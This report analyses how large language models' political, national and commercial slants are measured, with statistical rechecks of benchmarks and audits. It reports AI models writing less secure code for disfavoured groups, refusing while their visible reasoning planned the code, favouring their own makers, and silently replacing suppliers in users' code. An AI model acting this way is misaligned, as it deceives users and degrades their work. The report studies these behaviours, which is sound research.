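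The models' positions were closer to those of Democrats but still differed from them. Democratic voters were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models were at around −0.5. On half of the 20 issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. The comparison also depends on which issues the website covered and who chooses to vote there.

### Ratings by users

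Another approach leaves the definition of bias to readers. In one experiment, 10,007 people in the United States compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and made about 180,000 judgments of their slant. Participants, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. One widely used model seemed to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics. Instructing models to be more neutral reduced the perceived slant, apparently because the answers then contained more ambivalent words.

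If the judgments were spread evenly, each model took part in about 500 comparisons per topic. That is enough to measure a share to within 4 or 5 percentage points, though the margin is somewhat wider after accounting for each person making about 18 judgments.

These ratings show which way answers seem to lean, and agreement across party lines makes that direction harder to dismiss as partisan irritation, but they still measure impressions. A Democrat may recognise an answer as left-leaning and also think it correct. Wording also influences the ratings so much that a developer might improve them by adding "some argue" to each paragraph without changing which arguments the model presents.

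Language models were poor at predicting how people would rate the answers, so an automated test can't simply replace such a survey. The two may well give different results. OpenAI's researchers suggested in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) that the public probably perceives more bias than their measurements show.

### The developers' own tests

Anthropic's test combines 150 topics from US politics with nine types of task, which gives 1,350 pairs of prompts. The tasks include persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of the evidence. One pair, for example, consists of a request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and a request to argue for the Republicans'.

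The test produces three scores. Even-handedness is the share of pairs in which the model helps both users about equally, with similar depth and strength of evidence. The opposing-perspectives score is the share of answers that acknowledge the other side. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Llama 4 in 31%. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, and Grok 4 hardly ever refused.

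OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different kind of test, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded".

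A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue on which there are several legitimate viewpoints, when the user hasn't asked for one side only
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 0.107 and 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of bias.

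Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so zero is not a realistic target on this scale. The 30% reduction is small in absolute terms, at 0.03 or 0.04. If scores were spread as widely as possible, 500 independent prompts would give a margin of error of about the same size for the difference between two models. The real spread is probably much narrower, so the improvement may well be genuine.

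### What a score of 95% can resolve

If a model treats a share p of n independent pairs even-handedly, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

For a score of 95% on 1,350 pairs, the margin of error is 1.2 points either way if the pairs are independent. But nine pairs share each topic. If the model always passed or failed all nine together, the test would contain only 150 independent results and the margin would be 3.5 points. The table applies both assumptions to Anthropic's published scores. The 2026 figures are from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) and the system card, or safety report, published with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

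| Model | Date of score | Even-handedness | Margin, all pairs independent | Margin, only topics independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 97% | ±0.9 | ±2.7 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 96% | ±1.0 | ±3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% | ±1.2 | ±3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% | ±1.3 | ±3.8 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 89% | ±1.7 | ±5.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | 66% | ±2.5 | ±7.6 |
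| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% | ±1.0 | ±3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 95% | ±1.2 | ±3.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | 94.9% | ±1.2 | ±3.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 98.3% | ±0.7 | ±2.1 |

Llama 4's deficit is far too large to be chance, whether the pairs or only the topics are independent. GPT-5's deficit is probably real too. Even if only the topics are independent, its gaps from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 remain significant, though its gaps from the two Claude models do not. One-point gaps, such as the one between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, are not significant under either assumption. The three-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 could be real if the pairs are close to independent, but Anthropic itself treats the top four models as similar, and the disagreement between graders is a reason to do the same.

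Mythos 5.1 scored 3.4 points higher than Mythos 5, with about 23 uneven pairs instead of 69. This difference is well beyond chance if the pairs are independent, but not if only the topics are. Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to requests for funny stories with a political point and for arguments to convince the user. Pairs on the same topic evidently don't all pass or fail together, so the true margin of error is probably closer to the smaller figure, which assumes independent pairs. The score also depends heavily on the mix of tasks, so a user who never asks for funny stories would have noticed less of the improvement.

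Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. Anthropic reports that results may vary between runs by more than the confidence intervals suggest. It also reports that a system prompt can change even-handedness appreciably, and in the November 2025 comparison, Claude, Grok 4 and Llama 4 ran with their makers' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran without one. Scores from different dates are even harder to compare because Anthropic updates the test. The Mythos comparison avoids the last two problems because both models ran without a system prompt and the scores appear in the same document.

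A more serious limitation of the even-handedness score is that it doesn't show which side the model favoured. A score of 95% leaves about 68 uneven pairs out of 1,350. The signed gap would be five points if all of them favoured the left, and zero if they were split evenly. Recording the favoured side would let an auditor run McNemar's test on those pairs. A split of 43 to 25 would be significant, and it corresponds to a signed gap of only 1.3 points. The grader already judges which answer is better, so recording the side would require no extra grading.

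Anthropic does publish signed results for another test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which covers attributes such as age and race. A positive score means that a model's errors follow social stereotypes, and a negative score means that they go against them. Anthropic reports −0.91% for Mythos 5.1 on questions where the text gives the answer.

The 50% pass mark for "similarly helpful" can also hide a small, consistent slant. If a model gave the same side a slightly better closing argument in every pair, but the grader never judged the difference large enough to matter, the model would score 100%.

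OpenAI's score is also unsigned. OpenAI reports that charged liberal prompts increase bias more than charged conservative ones, but this doesn't show which side the bias favors. A model that echoes an angry liberal and a model that lectures one could both receive a high score on the same prompt. To find the direction, an auditor would need the scores for each kind of bias, separated by liberal and conservative prompts.

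### Rival ideas of neutrality

The benchmarks can disagree about a model even when all of them are accurate, because they compare it with different ideals.

| Design | What counts as neutral | Does the score show a direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | The centre of the questionnaire's scale | Yes |
| Röttger and colleagues' comparison with voters | The opinions of a chosen group of voters | Yes |
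| Ratings by users | Answers that readers perceive as fair | Yes |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | Equal effort for opposing requests | No |
| OpenAI's 500 prompts | No opinions of the model's own, and fair coverage | No |

There is no particular reason to treat the centre of the Political Compass as neutral. Debevc and colleagues note that it need not match the average opinion in any country, and that the test's propositions have hardly changed since 2001. The midpoint of public opinion is easier to justify as a reference point, and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* came closer to using it by placing models and American voters on one scale. But that midpoint moves with every election and differs between countries. A model that is neutral by this standard in the United States could be well to the right of centre in France.

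Measuring equal effort avoids the question of where the political centre is. But a chatbot that wrote an excellent partisan essay for every user and warmly agreed with each of them could get a perfect score for even-handedness. OpenAI's test would penalise it for amplifying users' views. That test could easily miss a different problem, where a model expresses no opinions and covers both sides of every neutral question, yet writes noticeably better essays for one party when users ask for advocacy.

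The benchmarks conflict most clearly over caveats. Suppose a user asks for an essay on why capitalism is good, and the model includes a paragraph on inequality. Anthropic's test counts this towards its score for opposing perspectives, which is higher for models that consider counterarguments more often. Röttger and colleagues call the same behaviour a subtle distortion, because the user didn't ask for the other side, so a developer cannot improve on both measures at once. They found it in GPT-4o-mini on 77 of the 212 issues when the framing was positive and on 86 when it was negative.

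Within about a month of each other, OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its least biased model yet and Anthropic's test ranked it fifth out of six models. Both findings can be true because OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with its own earlier models and used a different standard.

Axios notes that a US executive order from July 2025 aims to keep "woke" AI out of government, but that it was unclear how companies could comply. Without an agreed definition of political bias, a supplier could choose whichever benchmark made its model look best.

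### When the evidence is one-sided

Equal treatment is a poor goal when the evidence favours one side. If one user asks for research showing that vaccines cause autism and another asks for research showing that they don't, an honest model can offer far more evidence to the second user. A grader that looks for similar strength of evidence would mark the pair as uneven. A developer who trained a model to score better on such pairs would be teaching it to present the evidence as more balanced than it is. Truthfulness and political lean may also be connected. Röttger and colleagues cite 2024 work by Fulay and others, which found that models trained to be truthful tended to lean left.

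Defenders of equal treatment can reply that it applies only to open questions. Anthropic wants Claude to be factually accurate on any topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI asks for balanced coverage only on issues with several legitimate viewpoints. A model can also put equal effort into both sides without endorsing them equally, just as a debating coach can prepare both teams without believing that both are right.

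This reply works well for persuasive essays and stories, where the user has asked for advocacy. It is less convincing for requests to evaluate evidence, which Anthropic's test also includes. For those, an auditor would do better to compare each answer with what researchers know than with the answer to the opposite request. The two groups of tasks should be scored separately, so that legitimate differences on factual questions don't hide favouritism in the essays and can't be used to excuse it.

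Whoever builds a benchmark also has to decide which questions are open, and that decision can be slanted. If a developer classes one party's positions as settled fact, its benchmark will never count the resulting lean. Publishing the topics at least lets critics dispute the choice, and Anthropic has released its prompts. Evidence can't account for every lean either. Research may show whether the death penalty deters murder, but it can't settle whether the state should execute murderers. On that issue, the models in IssueBench were further from an even split than Democratic voters were.

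### What a national test misses

A good score on a national benchmark is very weak evidence against a narrow slant. Anthropic's test has nine pairs on each of 150 topics. Suppose a model is even-handed in 95% of pairs overall, but on one topic it favours one side in an additional 20% of pairs. This adds about two uneven pairs and lowers the overall score by 0.13 points, a small fraction of the margin of error. Checking each topic separately would hardly help, because about 11 of the 150 topics would have two or more uneven pairs by chance alone. OpenAI's test has even less data per topic, with only five prompts on each.

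These tests leave out many of the people and organisations that a slant could benefit. A model could favour one candidate over a rival from the same party and still be balanced between Democrats and Republicans. It could recommend one defence contractor over another without taking a position on defence spending. The Political Compass has no questions about current candidates, because its propositions are more than twenty years old. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests both concentrate on the United States, so they would probably miss a slant in a Brazilian election.

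Averages can hide a narrow slant even when the relevant topic is included. Röttger and colleagues found that, on a scale from 0 to 1, no two models' stances differed by more than 0.02 on average across the 212 issues. But Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B stood out on two issues, both about China. It was often neutral about the country's internet restrictions, which the other models generally criticised, and it usually wrote favourably about China's political system and almost never negatively.

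The writing templates are nevertheless a good starting point for a narrower audit, because an auditor can insert any name into them. Suppose the auditor puts two rival candidates into the same 1,000 templates, collects one answer to each prompt and counts the favourable ones. If 10% of the pairs are discordant, meaning that only one of the two answers is favourable, the audit has 80% power to detect a gap of 2.8 percentage points in favourable answers. Using all 3,916 templates would lower this to 1.4 points and cost about $39 at half a cent per answer, plus grading. The audit would only cover candidates the auditor had thought to compare.

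## What have large-sample comparisons of outputs found?

Researchers who compared thousands or millions of answers have found that several companies' models favour their own makers, and that models rate Western countries and firms above others and write code that relies on a few large suppliers. Differences in how often models refuse to help users from different countries are much smaller. In the best-known finding, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, reportedly writes less secure code for groups the Chinese government dislikes, but the published figures support that claim less firmly than headlines suggested.

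### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests whether irrelevant details about a customer change the quality of a model's code. Researchers at the American security company wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases, web development and cryptography. The plain system prompt told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a type of customer, a place or group, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The places and groups included Tibet, Hong Kong, the Uyghurs, the spiritual movement Falun Gong and Islamic State.

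CrowdStrike tested each model on 50 tasks under 121 configurations of the system prompt, running each combination five times. Each model therefore received 30,250 prompts, or 250 per configuration. CrowdStrike ran the openly available DeepSeek-R1 weights, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results. A language model graded each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human also scored 85 of the answers and agreed with the language model about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them.

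CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers with a plain prompt, and in 27.2% when the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. According to Lawfare, the plain-prompt figure for a Western open-source model was 16%. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure, and that a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed stronger effects.

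The refusals are easier to interpret because the gap between models is large enough to detect without a sophisticated test. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, R1's visible reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but the final answer was a one-line refusal.

### Rechecking the Tibet figure

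A rate of 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers out of 250. Against a baseline of 19% with the same number of answers,

z = (0.272 − 0.19) / √(2 × 0.231 × 0.769 / 250) ≈ 2.2,

which gives p ≈ 0.03. That would be significant if CrowdStrike had planned only this comparison, but a Bonferroni correction for 121 configurations lowers the threshold to about 0.0004. The Tibet result would miss it even if the baseline were known to be exactly 19%, because p would then be about 0.001.

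This calculation treats the answers as independent, although both configurations used the same 50 tasks. Pairing the answers by task could therefore raise z, but z would reach the corrected threshold only if differences between tasks accounted for more than 60% of the variance and mentioning Tibet had the same effect on every task. Checking this requires the results for each task, which CrowdStrike did not include in its post.

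Comparison with the plain prompt also doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning Tibet, because the configuration added an industrial control system too. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes an earlier Washington Post report on the same research, which gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems when the prompt named no place or group. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats the figure. Adding Tibet therefore raised the rate by 4.4 points rather than 8.2. With 250 answers per prompt, z is about 1.1 and p about 0.26, so chance could easily explain the difference.

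The same reports give 42.1% for a control system run by Islamic State. DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, which would leave about 97 answers for this configuration. The increase from 22.8% then has a p-value of about 0.0003, just below the corrected threshold. This increase is still poor evidence of a specifically Chinese slant, since Western models refused to help Islamic State at all. The tasks R1 accepted for the group may also have differed from those it refused.

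Pooling configurations that mention the same place or group would give a much better test. CrowdStrike did not publish the number of answers for each place or group, but its list of modifiers suggests how the 121 configurations arose. Thirteen contexts name a particular organisation, such as CrowdStrike itself, so it would make little sense to combine them with a place such as Tibet. The other 12 contexts combine with nine places or groups, with "none" counted in both lists, to make the remaining 108. If so, Tibet appeared in 12 configurations with 3,000 answers in total. An average increase of 4.4 points across those configurations would give a z of about 4, which would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. CrowdStrike's statement that Tibet had a significant effect may rest on a pooled comparison like this, but the company did not report its test or say whether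 it made that correction.

### Why the largest of many estimates is usually too large

CrowdStrike's summary says that sensitive topics raise the rate of severe flaws by "up to" 50%, so that figure is the largest increase. Six of the modifiers concern topics especially sensitive in China, which would make 72 configurations. If none of them had any effect and the true rate was 19% throughout, the observed rates, with 250 answers each, would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the highest of the 72 would average about 25%. Reporting only that configuration would then show a six-point increase due entirely to chance.

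This inflation, which statisticians call the winner's curse, also occurs when an effect is real. Each estimate combines the true effect with chance error, and the largest estimate is usually one that chance has raised. If a modifier really raises the rate from 19% to 23%, a comparison of 250 answers with 250 has only a one-in-five chance of detecting it. The observed gap has to exceed about seven points to be significant, so every significant result overstates the true gap of four points. On average, significant results show a gap of about nine points, more than twice the true one.

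The remedy is to choose the most striking configuration using one set of answers and measure it using a new set. To detect an increase from 22.8% to 27.2% with 80% power, an auditor needs about 1,500 answers for each version of the prompt, preferably on many more than 50 tasks. At ten cents each, the 3,000 answers for two versions would cost about $300, plus grading. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication.

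### A related test with a placebo

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, tested whether mentioning a critical industry changes the security of a model's code. They wrote one neutral task for each of nine kinds of security flaw, then adapted each one to eight sectors, including energy, healthcare and nuclear power. An intermediate version of each adapted prompt changed only the terminology, for example replacing a general database with a patient database. Running every prompt five times on each of seven models gave 5,355 evaluations. Two standard programs that scan for known flaws graded the code.

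The scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs written for neutral prompts, 13.2% of those written for prompts with only the terminology changed, and 11.4% of those written for prompts with a full industry description. The difference between the first and last figures was not significant (p ≈ 0.24), and no single sector differed significantly from the neutral prompts.

The study also included a placebo, a change that should have no effect if the proposed explanation is right. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran wrote equally detailed prompts about online shopping and online education, neither of which is critical infrastructure. The scanners flagged 10.5% of the resulting programs, close to the 11.4% for the critical sectors, so the importance of the industry did not cause whatever small effect the descriptions had. CrowdStrike's test had few such controls. The United States was the only place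 on its list without an obvious political sensitivity in China, so the test can't separate the effect of Tibet's politics from the effect of naming any remote region. Including Bhutan or Patagonia would have helped separate the two.

The null result in *SecDrift* is based on only three of its nine tasks, because the other six produced no flagged programs in any version. An analysis within tasks did find a significant shift towards safer code, but only for two kinds of flaw. The industry may not have caused that shift, because the full industry prompts also dropped the worked example and sometimes changed the task. The scanners also missed flaws. The researchers read 90 programs from the six unflagged tasks and judged 24 to be vulnerable.

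*SecDrift* doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's finding, because it did not test Tibet, Falun Gong or any other political trigger. It also got code from DeepSeek R1 for only 43% of prompts, and the scanners flagged only six of those 327 programs. The study also could not detect small effects in any one sector. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran put the smallest reliably detectable change at about nine percentage points, but that is for a fall from 14%, and by the same formula a rise would have to be about 13 points. Their estimate for the nuclear sector was 0.6 points below the neutral rate, with a margin of error of about six points either way, so the study could not rule out an increase like the 4.4 points for Tibet.

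### Nearly two billion data points about politicians, countries and companies

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), the largest audit, measures how much a name alone affects a model's judgement. The researchers generated about 1,000 sentences for each of 12 classification tasks, with a placeholder for the name. In one sentence, customer reviews of a company's flagship products noted recurring defects, and the model has to rate the products' quality. The sentence is meant to determine the rating, so the company's name should make no difference. The researchers inserted the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries, and ran the sentences on 16 open-weight models in three languages with four kinds of prompt. This produced 1.9 billion data points.

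For each name and sentence, they used the model's output probabilities to calculate an average rating, s. They then compared it with the ratings for every other name in the same sentence:

score = (s − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean rating across all names and σ is the standard deviation. A score of +1 means that the name drew a rating one standard deviation above the mean. Finally, they averaged each name's scores over all the sentences and compared groups of names.

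Averaging by name first matters because answers about the same name are not independent. The claim that models favour left-wing politicians is about politicians in general, so the relevant sample is the 984 people, not the roughly 750 million answers about them. If an analysis counted every answer separately, a difference of 0.0002 standard deviations between left and right would look statistically significant, even if a few unusually popular people accounted for it.

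Left-wing and centrist politicians averaged +0.040, and right-wing and far-right ones averaged −0.052. Elbouanani and colleagues give this gap an effect size of 0.96, which is large by the usual conventions. But that figure divides the gap by the spread of the politicians' averages, and averaging over thousands of sentences had already removed most of the noise. The gap is far too consistent to be chance, but in any one sentence it is only about 0.09 standard deviations, which would be almost impossible to notice in a single answer.

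Western countries scored +0.277 and Global South countries −0.053, a much larger gap. Western companies also scored 0.068 higher than companies from the Global South. Prompts in Russian and Chinese produced differences in the same direction as English prompts, but smaller. Averages across tasks could hide contrasts. Israel, for example, scored +0.149 on three tasks and −0.427 on the fourth, which concerned breaches of international law.

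Google had the highest score of the 1,200 companies, +0.82. Luck tends to inflate the highest of many scores (the winner's curse), but typically by only about 0.05 here, because thousands of sentences contributed to each score.

Each score is relative to the spread of ratings for its own sentence, so the scores can't be converted into percentage points, and a sentence in which names barely affect the ratings counts as much as one in which they affect them a lot. The audit also covers only classification, and none of the closed models that most people use. But its artificial sentences seem to be a fair substitute for natural ones, since names' scores on the two were strongly correlated in checks against four existing datasets.

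### Whom models refuse to help

A model can also favour one side by refusing to help the other. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) collected 495,936 answers from 24 models, 12 from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones. The power-shifting requests fell into three groups: gaining power without taking it from anyone, reducing someone else's power, and taking power from someone else. The control requests shifted no power but were of kinds that models sometimes refuse, such as dark fiction. None of the power-shifting requests specified a harmful method, so a refusal could not be a reaction to the method.

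To test for a geopolitical slant, the researchers gave the user and the other party nationalities, then swapped them. For example, an American user might want to take power from someone Chinese, or a Chinese user from an American. Across the 24 models, the refusal rate differed between the two directions by at most 1.7 percentage points in any group of requests. A placebo comparison of two neutral countries showed a difference of at most 0.5 points.

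Models were slightly more likely to help users from China or its allies reduce the power of people from the United States or its allies than the reverse, with about 17% lower odds of refusal. They also tended to refuse American users who wanted to take power from others, but favoured Americans who wanted to gain power at nobody's expense. Martorell and colleagues found no sign that American and Chinese models leaned in different directions, and no nationality slant in the control requests. They caution that China's allies in the study are poorer and less democratic than America's, so the result may not reflect alignment with either country.

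The models refused AI agents more often than people. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power-shifting request. Of the requests whose outcome changed, 71% to 76% changed towards refusal. The odds rose less for the control requests, so the models seemed particularly reluctant to help an agent shift power.

Language had large effects on refusals in individual models, but these mostly cancelled out across the group. To check that the effects were more than noise, the researchers calculated the odds ratio between each model's most and least refused languages, then recalculated it after shuffling the language labels. The real odds ratio was typically 1.5 to 2 times the shuffled one.

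A single language model graded every answer in *PowerBench*. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of 60 English answers, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. But 60 answers are too few to show whether its errors favour one nationality by a point or two.

### Suppliers and brands

Commercial slants can be much larger. In *The Invisible Hand*, an early study, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) analysed 591,083 answers that seven now-outdated models gave to programming requests, and recorded whose services the code used. For cloud hosting, Amazon's services, with 32% of the market, appeared in more than 30% of the programs, while Microsoft Azure, with 23%, appeared in only 2%. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs.

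Market share is a debatable benchmark, since the second most popular service need not be the second best choice for a short program. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", an odd way to request commercial cloud hosting. The large total also comes from a small number of distinct requests. The requests to write new code came from 145 specifications in 30 areas, or about five per area, and every model answered each one 20 times. The Azure figure is therefore precise for the few cloud hosting requests tested, but only suggestive for cloud hosting in general.

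In the same study, the models also received existing programs to debug, translate or extend. In 2% of these answers, or 11,582 cases, the model replaced the supplier in the user's code with a different one without being asked. This result can be interpreted without a benchmark for market share. Google was the most common replacement, and Microsoft's services were the most often replaced. In a separate test, 87% of human participants did not notice such a change.

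In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories. The models most often said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In 26 categories, the most common answer to a follow-up question about which brand they would pick differed from the most commonly named brand. The brands picked instead were mostly smaller or specialist ones, and models from different developers tended to pick the same ones.

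An auditor who compares one model with the others will miss this preference because all the models share it. Only an outside standard, such as independent product tests, could show whether Brooks deserves the recommendation.

National preferences vary between models. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* that Gemini and GPT markedly favoured American entities across more than 2,000 questions, while DeepSeek was more balanced.

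### Models and their own makers

Parikh found one very large difference between developers. Anthropic's models recommended Claude as an AI assistant in 92% of answers, compared with 15% for other developers' models. Ten answers from each side would be enough to detect a gap that large. This preference did not extend to other products, since Google's models recommended Chrome and Google's search engine less often than other developers' models did. The cause may lie more in the model's identity than in its maker's profits. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), which reports 72 experiments, attributes such favouritism to a model identifying an option with itself.

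Detecting subtler favouritism takes a more careful design. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. The models answered 25 kinds of question about the stories, such as whether a story was accurate or gave reason to boycott the company. Other models graded how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance.

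The analysis adjusted for the average favourability of each model and each story, because some models are more generous to everyone and some companies have worse scandals than others. It then measured the remaining difference when a model discussed its own maker. A score of 0 means no special treatment, and 1 means the model gave the most favourable possible answers about its maker and the least favourable possible answers about all the other companies.

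| Company | Favouritism towards itself | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

On the graders' scale of 1 to 5, xAI's result corresponds to about 0.6 points and OpenAI's to about 0.14. A reader would struggle to notice a difference of 0.14 points in any single answer. The results for Alibaba, Meta and Google were null, and their intervals exclude favouritism as strong as OpenAI's estimate.

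The graders did not appear to favour their own makers, which removes one obvious objection. The intervals describe these particular stories and are probably too narrow as a guide to future scandals, because DeepSeek and Alibaba had few stories and the analysis did not allow for how much the favouritism might vary between stories. Some of Anthropic's result may also reflect its models' disbelief. A keyword search found signs that they doubted the story in 22% of answers about Anthropic and 9% of those about other companies. Doubting bad news mainly when it concerns one's maker is still a form of favouritism, whatever the cause.

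### Effects found and effects the designs could detect

The table below compares the main results with the smallest effect that each design had an 80% chance of detecting at a 5% significance level. The calculations treat answers as independent, except in the entity audit, where they treat politicians as independent. The calculation for *SecDrift* also accounts for testing eight sectors, and the one for *PowerBench* assumes that 10% of pairs are discordant.

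| Comparison | Effect found | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike: control system in Tibet or with no place | 4.4 points | about 11 points |
| CrowdStrike: all Tibet prompts or all prompts with no place or group | not published | about 3 points |
| Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran: one sector or neutral prompts | at most 4.6 points | a fall of 9 or a rise of 13 points |
| Martorell and colleagues: US or Chinese side, 24 models together | at most 1.7 points | about 1 point |
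| Martorell and colleagues: the same, one model | varies | about 4.5 points |
| Zhang and colleagues: Amazon or Azure for cloud hosting | about 28 points | about 6 points |
| Elbouanani and colleagues: left or right politicians | 0.09 standard deviations | 0.02 standard deviations |
| Finke and Casper: own company or others | up to 0.148 | 0.018 to 0.026 |

Some of these limits are too low because the prompts are related. Zhang and colleagues had only about five requests on cloud hosting, but the 28-point gap they found is large enough to exceed even a much higher limit. For *PowerBench*, all 24 models answered the same requests, so the true limit for the group is probably above one point and close to the size of the effect.

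The total number of answers is a poor guide to how small a slant an audit can detect. CrowdStrike collected 30,250 answers from DeepSeek-R1 across 121 configurations, but a slant confined to one configuration would have to reach 11 points to show up reliably, or about 17 after correction for testing all of them. Finke and Casper used about 4,600 answers from Anthropic's models and could detect favouritism of roughly 2% of the scale. They devoted half of those answers to stories about Anthropic and graded them on a scale finer than yes or no.

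## What can real user traffic show, and how much of it is needed?

Records of real conversations show what people ask and how often a slant reaches them, which invented prompts cannot. A large provider handles enough conversations in about two days to measure a two-point slant on a topic that comes up once in 100,000 conversations. Simply comparing the recorded answers can still give the wrong result, because people who ask about one supplier differ from people who ask about another. The best-known published figure, OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, does not measure small slants.

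### What OpenAI's estimate counts

In October 2025, OpenAI applied the grading method from its 500-prompt test to a representative sample of ChatGPT's traffic. The grader again judged one answer at a time. The published rate is the share of all answers, including recipes, homework and computer code, that show signs of bias. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

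The overall rate of biased answers is hard to interpret because OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the share of answers that concerned politics. An overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political answer in 100 showed bias if 1% of all answers concerned politics, but one in ten if only 0.1% did.

A slant that appears only in aggregate does not raise the count of biased answers. Suppose a model summarises political disputes fairly but gives one party the last word in 52% of its summaries. No single summary shows any bias, so a grader that reads them one at a time should pass them all, and the measured rate of bias would be zero. If such summaries made up 1% of three billion answers a day, that party would get the last word in 600,000 more summaries a day than under an even split.

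### How many answers the estimate requires

OpenAI did not state how many answers it sampled. By the rule of three, an auditor who finds no biased answers needs a sample of about 30,000 to conclude that the rate is below 0.01%. With one biased answer in the sample, the minimum rises to about 47,000. Even at a true rate of 0.005%, fewer than one in four samples of 30,000 would contain no biased answers, and the auditor would need roughly 200,000 answers for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 0.01%. These samples are small for OpenAI, so sample size is probably not the main weakness of the estimate.

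The grader is a bigger concern. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 unbiased answers, the measured rate would be 0.1% even if no answer was biased, which is ten times the published figure. OpenAI's grader must therefore have wrongly flagged far fewer answers than that, unless the company removed the false flags afterwards. Such a low error rate is plausible, since a grader is unlikely to flag an answer such as a recipe for political bias. But a grader that flags almost nothing may also miss real bias, and OpenAI didn't publish how much its grader misses.

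The result also depends on how high a score OpenAI counts as "signs of bias". Even its own reference answers score above zero, so there must be a cut-off, but OpenAI didn't state it in the announcement.

Even a very low rate of bias can affect many answers. Samaa TV reported that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, who sent more than three billion messages a day. At a rate of 0.01%, up to 300,000 answers a day would show signs of bias. By July 2026, OpenAI had more than a billion active users across its products, according to CTV News. If each sent as many messages as users did a year earlier, the upper limit would be about 430,000 answers a day. This assumes the rate has not changed, although newer models have replaced those OpenAI tested.

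### How much traffic a narrow topic needs

Measuring a slant, unlike counting biased answers, requires comparing two groups of conversations. Suppose a model encourages users in one country two percentage points more often than users in another, but only when they ask about borrowing money, which makes up 1% of traffic. To detect this difference, an auditor needs the usual 9,811 relevant conversations per country, which means searching about 980,000 conversations in each country's traffic.

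If the auditor skips the filtering and compares all the answers to the two countries, the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.02, and detecting it takes about 98 million conversations per country. This assumes that about half the answers on other topics are encouraging too, which adds random variation. If the outcome were something that could occur only in conversations about borrowing, such as a recommendation to take a particular loan, skipping the filter would only double the number needed.

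The table gives the totals for both countries together.

| Topic's share of traffic | Conversations needed if the auditor filters first | Conversations needed if the auditor tests all traffic together |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19,622 | 19,622 |
| 1% | 2 million | 196 million |
| 0.1% | 20 million | 19.6 billion |
| 0.001% (one in 100,000) | 2 billion | 196 trillion |

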